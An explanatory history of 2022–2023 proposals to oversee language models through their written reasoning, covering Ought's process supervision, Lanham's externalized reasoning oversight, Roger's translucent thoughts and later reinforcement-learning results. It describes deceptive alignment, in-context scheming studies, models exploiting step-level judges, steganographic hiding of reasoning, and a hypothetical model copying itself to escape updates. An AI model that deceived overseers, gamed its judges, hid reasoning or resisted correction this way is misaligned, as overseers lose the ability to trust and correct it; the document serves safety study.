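# Why researchers expected language models to reason in readable text: externalized reasoning oversight and the translucent thoughts hypotheses, 2022–2023

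## What did it mean in 2022 for a language model to reason in text?

Externalized reasoning oversight is an AI safety proposal to supervise a language model by having it write out its reasoning before it answers, and then checking what it wrote. Tamera Lanham, a machine learning engineer who had turned to safety research, proposed it in August 2022. In April of that year, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, had made the related argument that people should supervise the steps of a system's work instead of its final results. The researcher Fabien Roger later argued in two posts, the second of them *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), that the first AI systems able to do all human intellectual work might well do their hardest thinking in text that people could at least partly read. Roger called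 this having translucent thoughts.

All of these arguments lean on a few facts about how language models compute and how developers train them.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that predicts text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the GPT models of the time. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each entry in the vocabulary coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and a little to words like "a" or "located".

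These models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position in the text draw on the numbers at earlier positions, so the list for "it" can pick up information about the noun it refers to. A small network then reworks the list at each position separately. GPT-3, the best-known language model when these texts appeared, has 96 layers. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the top layer's numbers at the last position. A single run from the input to the prediction of one token is called a forward pass.

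A forward pass represents everything as numbers, not words. Training sets the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. Ought pointed out that each layer ends up with whatever weights make the network as a whole work well. Engineers don't choose which layer will hold, for example, the digit to carry in an addition. If a layer does hold that digit, finding it among the layer's numbers takes a good deal of analysis. Interpretability, the research field that tries to decode these internal numbers, was young in 2022.

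To write more than one token, the software around the model picks a token at random according to the computed probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Later passes can use the internal numbers from earlier positions, but a given layer can use only what the layers below it produced there. A result that first appears at the top layer can therefore return to the bottom, where all 96 layers can process it again, only by becoming a token in the text, which a person can read.

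### How training shapes what gets written

Developers build such a model in stages, the largest of which is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of mostly human text, compares its predicted probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next, and uses an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the actual token becomes slightly more likely. A pretrained model can then continue a recipe, a legal contract or a half-finished algebra solution in the same form, because its training text contains many examples of each. Models in 2022 got their ability to write reasoning from the reasoning people had already written in textbooks, homework forums and lecture notes, so nobody had to invent a notation for it.

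Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The objective can still be to predict the next token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the training objective. People compare several answers from the model and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT that November. Pretraining teaches a model to match human text token by token, whereas RLHF makes whatever text earns a high score more likely, whether or not a person would have written it. Much of the later dispute about readable reasoning goes back to this difference.

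### One sum, answered two ways

Take a short problem. A library has 17 shelves with 24 books on each, and it lends out 129 books. How many are left?

Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has to reply immediately. The correct answer is 279, which we can treat as a single token. In one forward pass, the model has to multiply 17 by 24, keep the result, 408, in its activations, subtract 129, and put most of the probability on "279". A large model may manage this. A smaller one may well answer 289 or 269, since numbers of about that size tend to follow questions of this kind. In either case, the reader sees only a number and cannot tell how the model arrived at it.

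Now suppose the model writes steps first: "Ten shelves hold 240 books and seven shelves hold 168. That makes 408 books. After lending out 129, the library has 279." No single pass has to do more than a small piece of the work. The pass that produces "408" only has to add two numbers that are already in the text, and the pass that produces "279" only has to subtract. Each intermediate result leaves the network as a token and comes back in as input. (Roger later turned this observation into a count of the computational steps available with and without written text.)

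The text between the question and the final answer is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It appeals to overseers because it can show where an answer went wrong. If the model had written 178 for the seven shelves, a reader could find the error and see why the final number was off by ten.

A reasoning trace can contribute to an answer only if it comes before the answer. If a model writes "279" and then explains itself, the explanation comes too late to have affected the number. Roger gives the example of ChatGPT answering "A" to a question and then writing four paragraphs on why the answer is "A". But a trace that comes first may not have contributed either. A strong model could compute 279 in the first forward pass and still write out the multiplication, because that is how worked solutions look. The text would be identical, so the arithmetic example can't show how faithful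 the trace is, meaning how far it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### The results that set off the safety arguments

Hobbyists seem to have been the first to get language models to reason in text. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's site, lists anonymous posts from 2020 on the message board 4chan in which users led GPT-3 through arithmetic in conversations with fictional characters. It also lists a tip from another user that year, who found it helpful to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

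In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving a final answer. The tasks included adding long numbers and working out, line by line, what a short computer program would do. Models that wrote out the steps did clearly better than models that answered directly. The researchers had shown these models the step-by-step format in training or in examples, so the results didn't show whether an ordinary pretrained model could reason this way on problems in everyday language.

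In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues got language models to write out their reasoning without extra training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning spelled out, and let the model continue in the same style. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems like the one about the library, Google's largest model at the time answered about 18% of problems correctly with ordinary examples and about 57% with worked ones. Small models gained little or nothing. Scientific American credits this Google team with the term "chain-of-thought prompting" and describes it as a way to get models to show their "thinking" (the quotation marks are the magazine's).

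Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples too. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. For a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Those five words are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. More likely, it already had the ability after training and used it only when the prompt led it to.

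By the summer of 2022, Minerva's score on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, stood out. Minerva was a Google model that Lewkowycz and colleagues had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It scored 50.3% when the researchers had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. With one solution per problem, it got about a third right.

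Since these results, developers have begun training models to reason at length before they answer. Examples in the directory's 2025 entries include DeepSeek's paper on using reinforcement learning to bring out reasoning in its R1 model and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 "with thinking built in".

These results mattered to safety researchers in 2022 because everyone building models has a commercial reason to resist a safety method that makes a model worse at its job. Here the readable version of the model was also the more capable one, at least on some tasks. The evidence came almost entirely from mathematics, logic puzzles and code, and Sprague and colleagues later reported in the title of a 2024 paper that chain of thought helps "mainly on math and symbolic reasoning". Roger cited Minerva and the scratchpad paper in support of the translucent thoughts hypotheses, but immediately added that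 he had seen no convincing example of a language model doing well on a task that takes an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. So in March 2023 the claim that models would do their most difficult planning in text was an extrapolation from school mathematics, and Roger was fairly open about that.

### The worry that readable reasoning was meant to meet

The usual way to check a language model is to look at its output. Ought worried that such checks rely on proxies for what people want, which cannot fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. It expected that a sufficiently capable system trained to score well would eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. Such tampering could involve compromised sensors or corrupted institutions.

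A more specific version of the worry is called deceptive alignment. Suppose training has left a model with long-term goals that its developers did not intend, and the model can work out that it is in training. If it gave poor answers, training would change its weights, and its goals along with them. The best way for it to protect its goals would be to give exactly the answers its developers want to see. Once it concluded that training was over and people were relying on it, it would best serve those same goals by behaving very differently.

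Roger spells out the chain of thought this would take, drawing on work by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The model infers that it is probably in training and that a low error now will keep its goals intact. It then works out what the training setup rewards and outputs the next token that fits. An honest model would output the same token through different reasoning, so someone who grades only outputs can't tell the two apart. But if a model has to write such reasoning down in order to carry it out, the overseer can read it and stop the model before it acts.

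In 2022, a language model that deceived its overseers was a thought experiment, but researchers have since begun to test for such deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave leading models a goal in the prompt and a situation in which deception would serve it, and several of the models deceived their overseers. These results still fall short of the case considered in 2022, in which a model acquires a hidden goal in training and protects it on its own initiative.

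### The four texts

- 6 April 2022: Ought publishes *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* on its website and makes the case for breaking long tasks into steps that people can understand and supervise directly.
- 3 August 2022: Lanham posts *Externalized Reasoning Oversight: A Research Direction for Language Model Alignment*, which proposes to make models think out loud and to use the written reasoning as a channel for supervision.
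- November 2022: Roger posts *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, which argues that a model trained only to predict human text will be unable to plan a deception without leaving readable signs of it.
- 9 March 2023: Roger posts *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, which turns the argument into three explicit hypotheses and asks what safety researchers should work on if they are true.

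## Why did Ought want to supervise reasoning steps instead of results?

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote Ought's April 2022 post while their organisation was building an assistant for scientific research. Users of such an assistant often can't tell from an answer whether it is right, so Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted developers to check the work behind the answer and train systems on judgements of that work. They credited most of the ideas to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, who published an experiment on the question later that year.

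### From MuZero to a literature review

The post places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, a developer picks a measure of final performance and trains every part of the system to improve it. At the process-based end, people split the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly.

Ought's example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has three networks. One turns the board position into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third predicts good moves and the value of the position. Training tunes all three together for the reward they produce, so the internal state doesn't have to match anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game that a person could inspect.

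To illustrate the other end of the spectrum, Stuhlmüller and Byun began with things people already trust without a record of past results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. The post then sketches a literature review as a similar example. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The reviewer first makes the question precise (what kind of iron, what benefit) and searches for studies. The reviewer then checks whether each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble the person asking, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer discards studies that fail these checks and combines any that remain into an answer. If none remain, the reviewer loosens the question and starts again.

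Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this was far from a great process. Still, a reader can object to one line, such as the standard for bias, without knowing the true effect of iron.

The difficult part is splitting a long task into short pieces like these, which Ought called factored cognition. Each piece has to make sense on its own, so that a person can demonstrate it or grade an attempt at it. A designer can split the task in advance, or the system can split it as it works, since deciding how to split a task is itself a task that people can demonstrate and grade.

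### One question-answering system, built three ways

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between the two ends. One of their examples is a system that answers questions using documents.

In the outcome-based design, the developer trains a single network to map questions to answers and tunes its document retrieval in the same process. The process-based design uses separate networks to turn the question into web searches, pick relevant extracts from the results, and condense a long answer into a short one. People demonstrate each task or grade attempts at it, and nobody adjusts the search network based on the final summary. The intermediate design keeps these stages, but instead of imitating human searches, it learns whichever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers. According to Ought, OpenAI's WebGPT worked this way.

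Suppose raters give higher marks to confident answers, and searches that land on supplement sellers' pages tend to produce confident answers about iron. The intermediate system can then learn to look for such pages, even though every search it makes is in plain English. In the process-based system, a person grades the search itself and would mark down one that avoids clinical trials. But if the graders have poor ideas about searching, the system will learn those.

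### Tasks without results, and results that mislead

Developers can train AI on outcomes only when they can observe them, and for many important tasks the outcomes take decades to appear or never do. A developer can find out in minutes whether a video held someone's attention, but would have to wait thirty years to measure a vaccine's effects after that long. Ought listed long-range forecasting, policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research among the tasks with this problem. If developers could train only on outcomes, AI would get better at persuading people in short conversations and at designing toxic molecules, but would stay poor at working out what to do about either. Ought hoped to correct this imbalance by breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge today.

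The other reason was the worry, described earlier, that a capable system would eventually find it easier to tamper with a measure of success than to succeed. In their post, Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed building the system from components whose roles people understand, each with an argument for why it will fill its role. Such a system would have less need for an overall score, and so less to game. They thought this would also help against hidden goals, which they considered most dangerous in a model able to conceal extensive knowledge, on the scale of a new branch of science. A component with little computing power and memory has less room to conceal that much.

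### Which way the field would drift

In the post, Stuhlmüller and Byun called both approaches attractors, meaning conditions that a field tends to settle into and then has trouble leaving. They acknowledged that the outcome-based attractor was stronger. A developer who starts with a sensible division of labour can almost always improve some overall metric by training all the parts together on it, and soon the parts no longer do what their names suggest. Because such an architecture is hard to reverse once it is entrenched, they wanted people to develop process-based methods before anyone badly needed them.

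Their case for a process-based attractor depends on the system checking changes to itself. One part proposes a change, such as new weights that raise an overall score, and gives reasons for it. Another part evaluates the proposal and rejects it if it would blur the roles of the components. A commenter on the post agreed that such an evaluator would keep the system modular, but doubted that owners would install one when they face strong pressure to train for the result. The commenter saw more hope in cost, because a company building a robotic arm can buy general-purpose vision and action networks more cheaply than it can train its own system from camera to motor.

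A reply to this comment pointed out that owners have selfish reasons to care about process too, since a system trained only for results may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training. This is fair, but a company can respond by training on more varied conditions, which is still outcome-based. Another commenter doubted that large process-based systems are easier to understand, because thousands of lines of human-written code can fail in ways nobody foresees. The commenter suggested that it might be better to focus scarce human attention on specifying the outcome.

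Ought considered it "up in the air" whether process-based or outcome-based systems would prevail. End-to-end training had already beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and the post describes OpenAI and DeepMind as better equipped for outcome-based work. But it suggests that impressive results from process-based feedback could change researchers' habits.

### What has to be true for this to work

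Supervising reasoning steps works only if important tasks can be broken into steps that people can judge, and if a series of steps that each look reasonable usually leads to a good result. Each step must also contain little opaque computation, because otherwise people are again grading the output of something they don't understand.

The argument does not require language models to be incapable of hidden reasoning. Limiting the opaque computation is a job for the engineers, who choose how finely to split the work and how large a network to assign to each piece. Roger's later argument depends on a fact about the models themselves, namely how much they can work out before they have to write something down. Ought's argument could survive if that fact turned out to be false, though the engineers would have to work with smaller pieces. (Rewarding steps also changes how a model writes them, a conflict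 with later proposals to leave the reasoning trace alone.)

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems also used in the early chain-of-thought papers. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle.

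They also trained two types of reward model to judge solutions, one using final answers alone and the other using people's marks of the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time the system generated 96 solutions to each problem and chose among them by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people check how often solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step.

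| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward correct answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
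| Reward high scores from the answer-trained reward model | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training produced nearly equal accuracy on final answers, and outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while worked solutions needed hundreds. But outcome supervision produced worse reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". A check on answers would reward that solution in full. The figures for faulty steps are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. In the first two rows of the table, the ranges between the strictest and most lenient counts overlap.

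The last row of the table shows a surprising result: training against a judge that had learned only from final answers removed most of the faulty steps. The researchers found that the judge's verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer, and warned that the effect might be limited to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

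OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied models built from GPT-4 to the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, covering 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.77. Lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to about 0.08. They trained a second reward model using only final answers.

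For each test problem, a separate model wrote many solutions, and the researchers checked the one that a reward model ranked highest. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over the reward model trained on answers widened as the number of solutions grew. On recent school and competition exams that the models could not have seen, it picked a correct solution for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

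The two judges had learned from very different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with small models. They used their large step-trained judge in place of human labellers and attached different kinds of labels to identical sets of solutions. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near-tie in the DeepMind study to its small number of step labels. They also concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, which is the performance a developer gives up for a safer method, meaning that it improved performance. For a year or so this looked like the impressive result that Ought had hoped for.

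This was weaker evidence about safety than it seemed. Lightman and colleagues supervised only the judge. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so no model could learn to please or fool the judge. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless promoted process supervision as a method that "directly trains the model" to reason in ways people endorse. The labellers could also see the correct final answer while they marked the steps, and DeepMind's annotators had a full reference solution. Ought's main case concerned questions for which nobody has a known answer or a reference solution.

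Uesato and colleagues argued, much as Ought did, that if people rate each action when it is proposed, a system gains nothing from later changing what its users want. They listed this among the motivations that still lacked empirical support, since a word problem gives a system nothing to tamper with. They expected supervising steps and supervising results to differ more in settings where a system can benefit from manipulating people. They also noted that a written trace need not show a model's internal reasoning.

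### Byrnes's critique

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published the most detailed criticism in July 2023, in a post now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. (MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a later name for the idea.) He criticized a version by Holden Karnofsky, who had cited Ought's post. In Karnofsky's version, an AI thinks in isolation, up to a fixed time limit, and then proposes one action. People sometimes audit the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses only their verdict. The AI's thinking can remain completely opaque.

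Byrnes's first complaint applies to any version. If an AI prints a plan, thinks, and prints the next part, the printouts look like a process, but each one is also the outcome of whatever happened inside the AI before it appeared. He said the label confuses "a plan and a hope". Developers plan to reward good printouts and hope the printouts describe everything important that is going on.

Byrnes did accept that Karnofsky's scheme solves a narrower problem. An AI that grabs a little money or influence during a task may do the task better, and ordinary training would then reinforce the grabbing. Training that ignores an action's real consequences can't reinforce this. Byrnes thought the larger danger was an AI that acquires long-term goals during its private thinking and acts on them later, when no audit can undo the harm. Karnofsky thought process-based supervision made this noticeably less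 likely.

Byrnes felt more strongly about the alignment tax, the performance lost by supervising steps instead of results. He imagined an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what tempering temperature the factory uses for its steel. The question might be brilliant or pointless, and an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell which. This kind of training rewards the AI only for how the proposal looks to the auditor, so a useful proposal has to look better than a million similar ones that would not advance the project. To pick it out reliably, the auditor would have to redo much of the work. Byrnes concluded that the tax might be close to infinite for very capable systems, but allowed that it could be zero or negative for the models of 2023, which fits what Lightman and colleagues had measured.

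The usual reply is that judging a proposal is easier than thinking of one, so a system can surpass its supervisors and still learn from them. This argument holds for a mathematical proof, but much less for the aeroplane bolts, where the difficulty is a lack of context.

Byrnes set Ought's version aside because it relies on restricting the opaque computation inside each step. He was open to the idea that a language model can't do enough thinking in one forward pass to devise a plot. But he said that with so little hidden thinking, he would stop worrying about betrayal and start doubting that the AI could do much useful work. This is a serious dilemma for Ought. Later models have weakened the doubt about usefulness, since they do a great deal of useful work through long series of forward passes with text in between. As far as outsiders can tell, their developers did not achieve this by judging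 the steps.

### How the race went

Signs of trouble first appeared when researchers used step-level judges to train the model that writes the solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had left for later. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan et al., 2023) found that rewarding individual steps raised accuracy on GSM8K but unexpectedly lowered it on MATH.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively, and reports a score of 94.8% on MATH. Neither it nor the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) discloses what the training rewarded. The published documents therefore don't support the claims people have made that o1 is a victory for one side or the other.

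The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between two tags. The developers placed no other constraint on the reasoning because they suspected that patterns defined by people would hold the model back, which is nearly the opposite of Ought's view.

For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm compared each solution's reward *r* with the others in its group:

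*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and each earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Ignoring the formatting rule, each correct solution then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step in the correct solutions more likely, including wrong steps that happened to lead to the right answer. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it scored 95.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Nobody had labelled any reasoning steps for it. Its reasoning was hard to read in places and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

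*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes why DeepSeek gave up on step-level rewards after trying them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. When a network did the judging, the model being trained inevitably learned to exploit it, and retraining the judge added work.

*DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned judges of outcomes as well as of steps, because both can be exploited. The rewards that worked came from a fixed rule that compared answers with a key, or from running code against tests. The comparison was therefore between rules and learned judges, and mathematics has good rules for checking answers but none for checking steps. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) goes too far when it cites R1's success as evidence that step-level rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

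Ought had expected systems to game measures of outcomes, but models can also game learned judges of steps. In the experiments in *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on the sum of its step rewards produced more steps of general thinking and fewer that attempted the solution. Under another scheme, it learned to put everything into one enormous step, which left the judge no sequence to check. The researchers addressed this by adding a reward for verified final answers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises work finding that such judges also tend to fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that they often rely on shallow signs of consistency, and notes that developers are deploying them more and more.

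The meaning of "process supervision" has also shifted. Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes, and *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several. One popular method has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by how often the finished solutions reach the correct answer. That gives feedback on every step, but it is outcome supervision in Ought's sense, because nobody judges whether the step itself is sensible. *LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs line by line. This is closer to the original idea, though it works only where a formal proof is possible. For AI agents that take actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes methods that estimate this from the eventual outcome.

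Outcome rewards have limits too. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, they all receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for the methods that followed R1, one of which discards such questions. For tasks like writing, which have no reliable check, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training against a learned judge risked teaching the model to exploit the judge. Its report leaves such tasks as an open challenge. Forecasting and policy, the tasks Ought cared about most, also lack a reliable check.

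## What did externalized reasoning oversight propose?

Ought wanted engineers to design the steps of a task and limit how much a model could do inside each one. In her August 2022 post, Lanham instead started from the steps that language models already wrote under chain-of-thought prompting, and set out what would have to be true before anyone could use those steps for oversight. She wrote the post during SERI MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research, and called it a sketch.

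Lanham used "externalized reasoning" to mean chain-of-thought prompting and similar methods. She wanted to catch models whose reasoning led them toward deception or gaining power. Such reasoning could involve convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as staying switched on, that help with almost any final goal. Lanham had little faith in RLHF applied to answers alone, since a deceptively aligned model could give the answers its trainers wanted until its release.

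For this to work, Lanham wrote, researchers would have to be able to assess whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, create models that do reason authentically, and oversee what those models write. An overseer would then examine the reasoning that produced an answer, which should give stronger guarantees than examining the answer. She thought work on all three could start at once with the models of 2022.

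The proposal doesn't assume that models already reason honestly in text. Lanham later made this explicit in her forum comments, posted as tamera and collected in *All of tamera's Comments + Replies*. She said that people should measure how faithful a chain of thought is on a given task instead of trusting it blindly, and shouldn't rely on it for oversight where its faithfulness is low.

### Testing whether the reasoning is authentic

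Lanham admitted that her notion of authenticity was still vague. She wanted it to cover whatever an overseer needs to trust that "disapproved reasoning couldn't go undetected". In a comment on the post, Stuhlmüller summed up authentic reasoning as legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. Roger's later summary uses "straightforward" instead of "legible".

Even in the library problem from earlier, a trace can have some of these properties and lack others. If a model already has the answer and writes out the multiplication only for show, its trace is legible but not causally responsible for the answer. If a model does use the multiplication but also considers, without writing it down, whether anyone will check the calculation, its trace is incomplete. And if a model used its choice between "240 books" and "240 volumes" to encode a message to itself, the text would not be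 straightforward.

No trace can be complete in the literal sense. Even the forward pass that writes "408" has to add two numbers, and nobody sees it do so. What matters for Lanham's purpose is whether the unwritten part could contain something an overseer would object to, and that depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write. (Roger later argued that overseers could manage with less than the full standard.)

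Lanham pointed out that people can edit a reasoning trace as well as read it, which makes it possible to test. In the library problem, a tester could change the 168 books on the last seven shelves to 178 and have the model continue from there. If it now answers 289, the answer depended on the altered text. If it still answers 279, the model may not have been using the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. One edit can't distinguish these cases, so a tester would need several kinds of intervention.

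Lanham kept her list of tests in a separate document, behind a link that readers had to correct by hand, because she worried that a web scraper would otherwise add the tests to a future model's training data. A commenter suggested also including a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude documents from training.

Lanham acknowledged that the tests gave only qualitative evidence and that even all of them together were far from foolproof. She said she had barely touched the question of what it means for a model to be "actually using" its reasoning, or for one step to be "necessary". To make progress, she suggested a procedure from the Alignment Research Center, in which one person proposes a method, another looks for a case that breaks it, and the first tries to repair it. In July 2023 she posted about experiments on measuring faithfulness that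 grew out of this part of the plan.

One commenter thought meeting this condition would be as hard as solving interpretability itself. If researchers could confirm that a model's text reflects all of its internal thinking, they would be close to solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when it could hide it. Nobody had solved that problem, so the commenter doubted that Lanham had reduced alignment to an easier one.

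This seems right for the general case, since a test that could certify the absence of hidden reasoning in any model would be an enormous achievement. But checking whether an answer depends on the text doesn't require decoding the network's internal numbers. Another commenter, who was fairly optimistic, suggested corrupting some tokens in the trace, or some of the internal representations, and observing the effect. Such tests can expose an inauthentic trace, but they are much weaker at showing that a trace is authentic, which Lanham's definition requires.

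### Making a model depend on its text

Lanham also wanted ways to build models that pass the tests, because good tests are of little use if every model fails them. She saw the design of these models as a second safeguard in case the tests missed something. The models would also have to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, or nobody would adopt them as a safe alternative.

Lanham's most direct suggestion was to give the model fewer parameters, possibly by using fewer layers. A model with 24 layers can chain together fewer results than one with 96 before it has to write something down. She thought a shallower model might also ease the fear that a sophisticated one could anticipate and evade the authenticity tests. Removing layers reduces performance, but she hoped the written steps would make up for the lost depth. If they didn't, she said, this approach alone wouldn't be competitive.

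Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, try something close to this. They add exits at intermediate layers of an existing transformer and train the model to exit earlier when it can predict the next token without deep computation. The goal is a model that reasons at greater length in text. Because the deeper layers remain available for difficult tokens, this may reduce performance less than removing them would. It also gives a weaker guarantee, since a model could still use the full depth for reasoning it doesn't write down. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes the motive as keeping models that reason in their internal states from displacing models that reason in text. By that account, researchers have put comparatively little effort into this, perhaps because it is unclear what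 technical work would help.

Lanham took her other idea from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, a paper about preventing decisions that favour a particular group. The law may forbid such decisions, so a bank might want its software to work from a summary of each loan applicant that contains no information about group membership. The method trains two networks against each other. One produces the summary, and the other, the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from it. Training pushes the first network towards summaries from which the adversary can't predict the group accurately.

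In Lanham's version, the information to remove is the answer to the question. The adversary reads the model's internal states partway through its reasoning and tries to predict the answer. If the model has written only "Ten shelves hold 240 books" and the adversary can already extract the answer, 279, the model has done the sum without writing it out. Training then adjusts the weights to make the adversary fail. If this works, the model has to go through the written steps to reach the answer.

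Lanham called this far from a complete solution, and one of her concerns was the range of examples used in training. A model that has learned not to settle arithmetic questions early may still settle questions about its own shutdown early. If the adversary fails to find an answer, the model might not have reached one yet, or it could hold the answer in a form this particular adversary can't decode. Removing early guesses could also make the model perform worse, because a competent reasoner often has a rough idea of the answer halfway through and uses it to decide what to try next.

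A commenter observed that people also think in a stream of words, and that even in private they make up respectable reasons for decisions they have already made on other grounds. The commenter asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham replied that her tests should ideally catch reasoning that isn't responsible for the conclusion. Where the tests failed, she said, the way a model was built or prompted could still provide some assurance. She gave the example of Selection-Inference, a DeepMind method from earlier that year.

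Selection-Inference splits reasoning across separate contexts. For example, the model might be given the facts that Rex is a terrier, terriers are dogs, dogs chase cats and Tom is a cat, and asked whether Rex chases Tom. The first prompt contains all of this, and the model selects a few relevant facts, perhaps the two about terriers. A separate prompt contains only those two facts, and the model infers from them that Rex is a dog. The new fact joins the list and the cycle repeats. The model can't skew the inference towards a preferred answer, because the inference prompt doesn't include the question.

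The model has the question while it selects facts, so its selection can strongly influence the answer. Lanham claimed only that the design might reduce the chance of long chains of motivated reasoning. Each selection is at least short and visible, so an overseer could ask why the model left a fact out.

### Blocking actions and training on approval

Lanham saw two uses for authentic reasoning. One is to filter the output of deployed models. Before the output has any effect, automated tools scan the reasoning for signs of deception, instrumental goals or plans that reach beyond the task. If they find any, they stop the action and raise an alarm. For example, if a model that looks after a company's servers wrote that it should first copy itself elsewhere so that the next update can't change it, the filter would block the copy command. Lanham noted that the tools could be simpler than the model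 they watch. This helps because a monitor as capable as the model would raise the same questions of trust.

A filter works poorly if ordinary training produces objectionable reasoning all the time. For that case, Lanham proposed fine-tuning the model with RLHF on people's approval of the reasoning itself. She warned that this could start to look like optimizing against one's own interpretability technique, which might push the model to obfuscate its reasoning. She advised anyone who trains a model this way to be especially wary of steganography, messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

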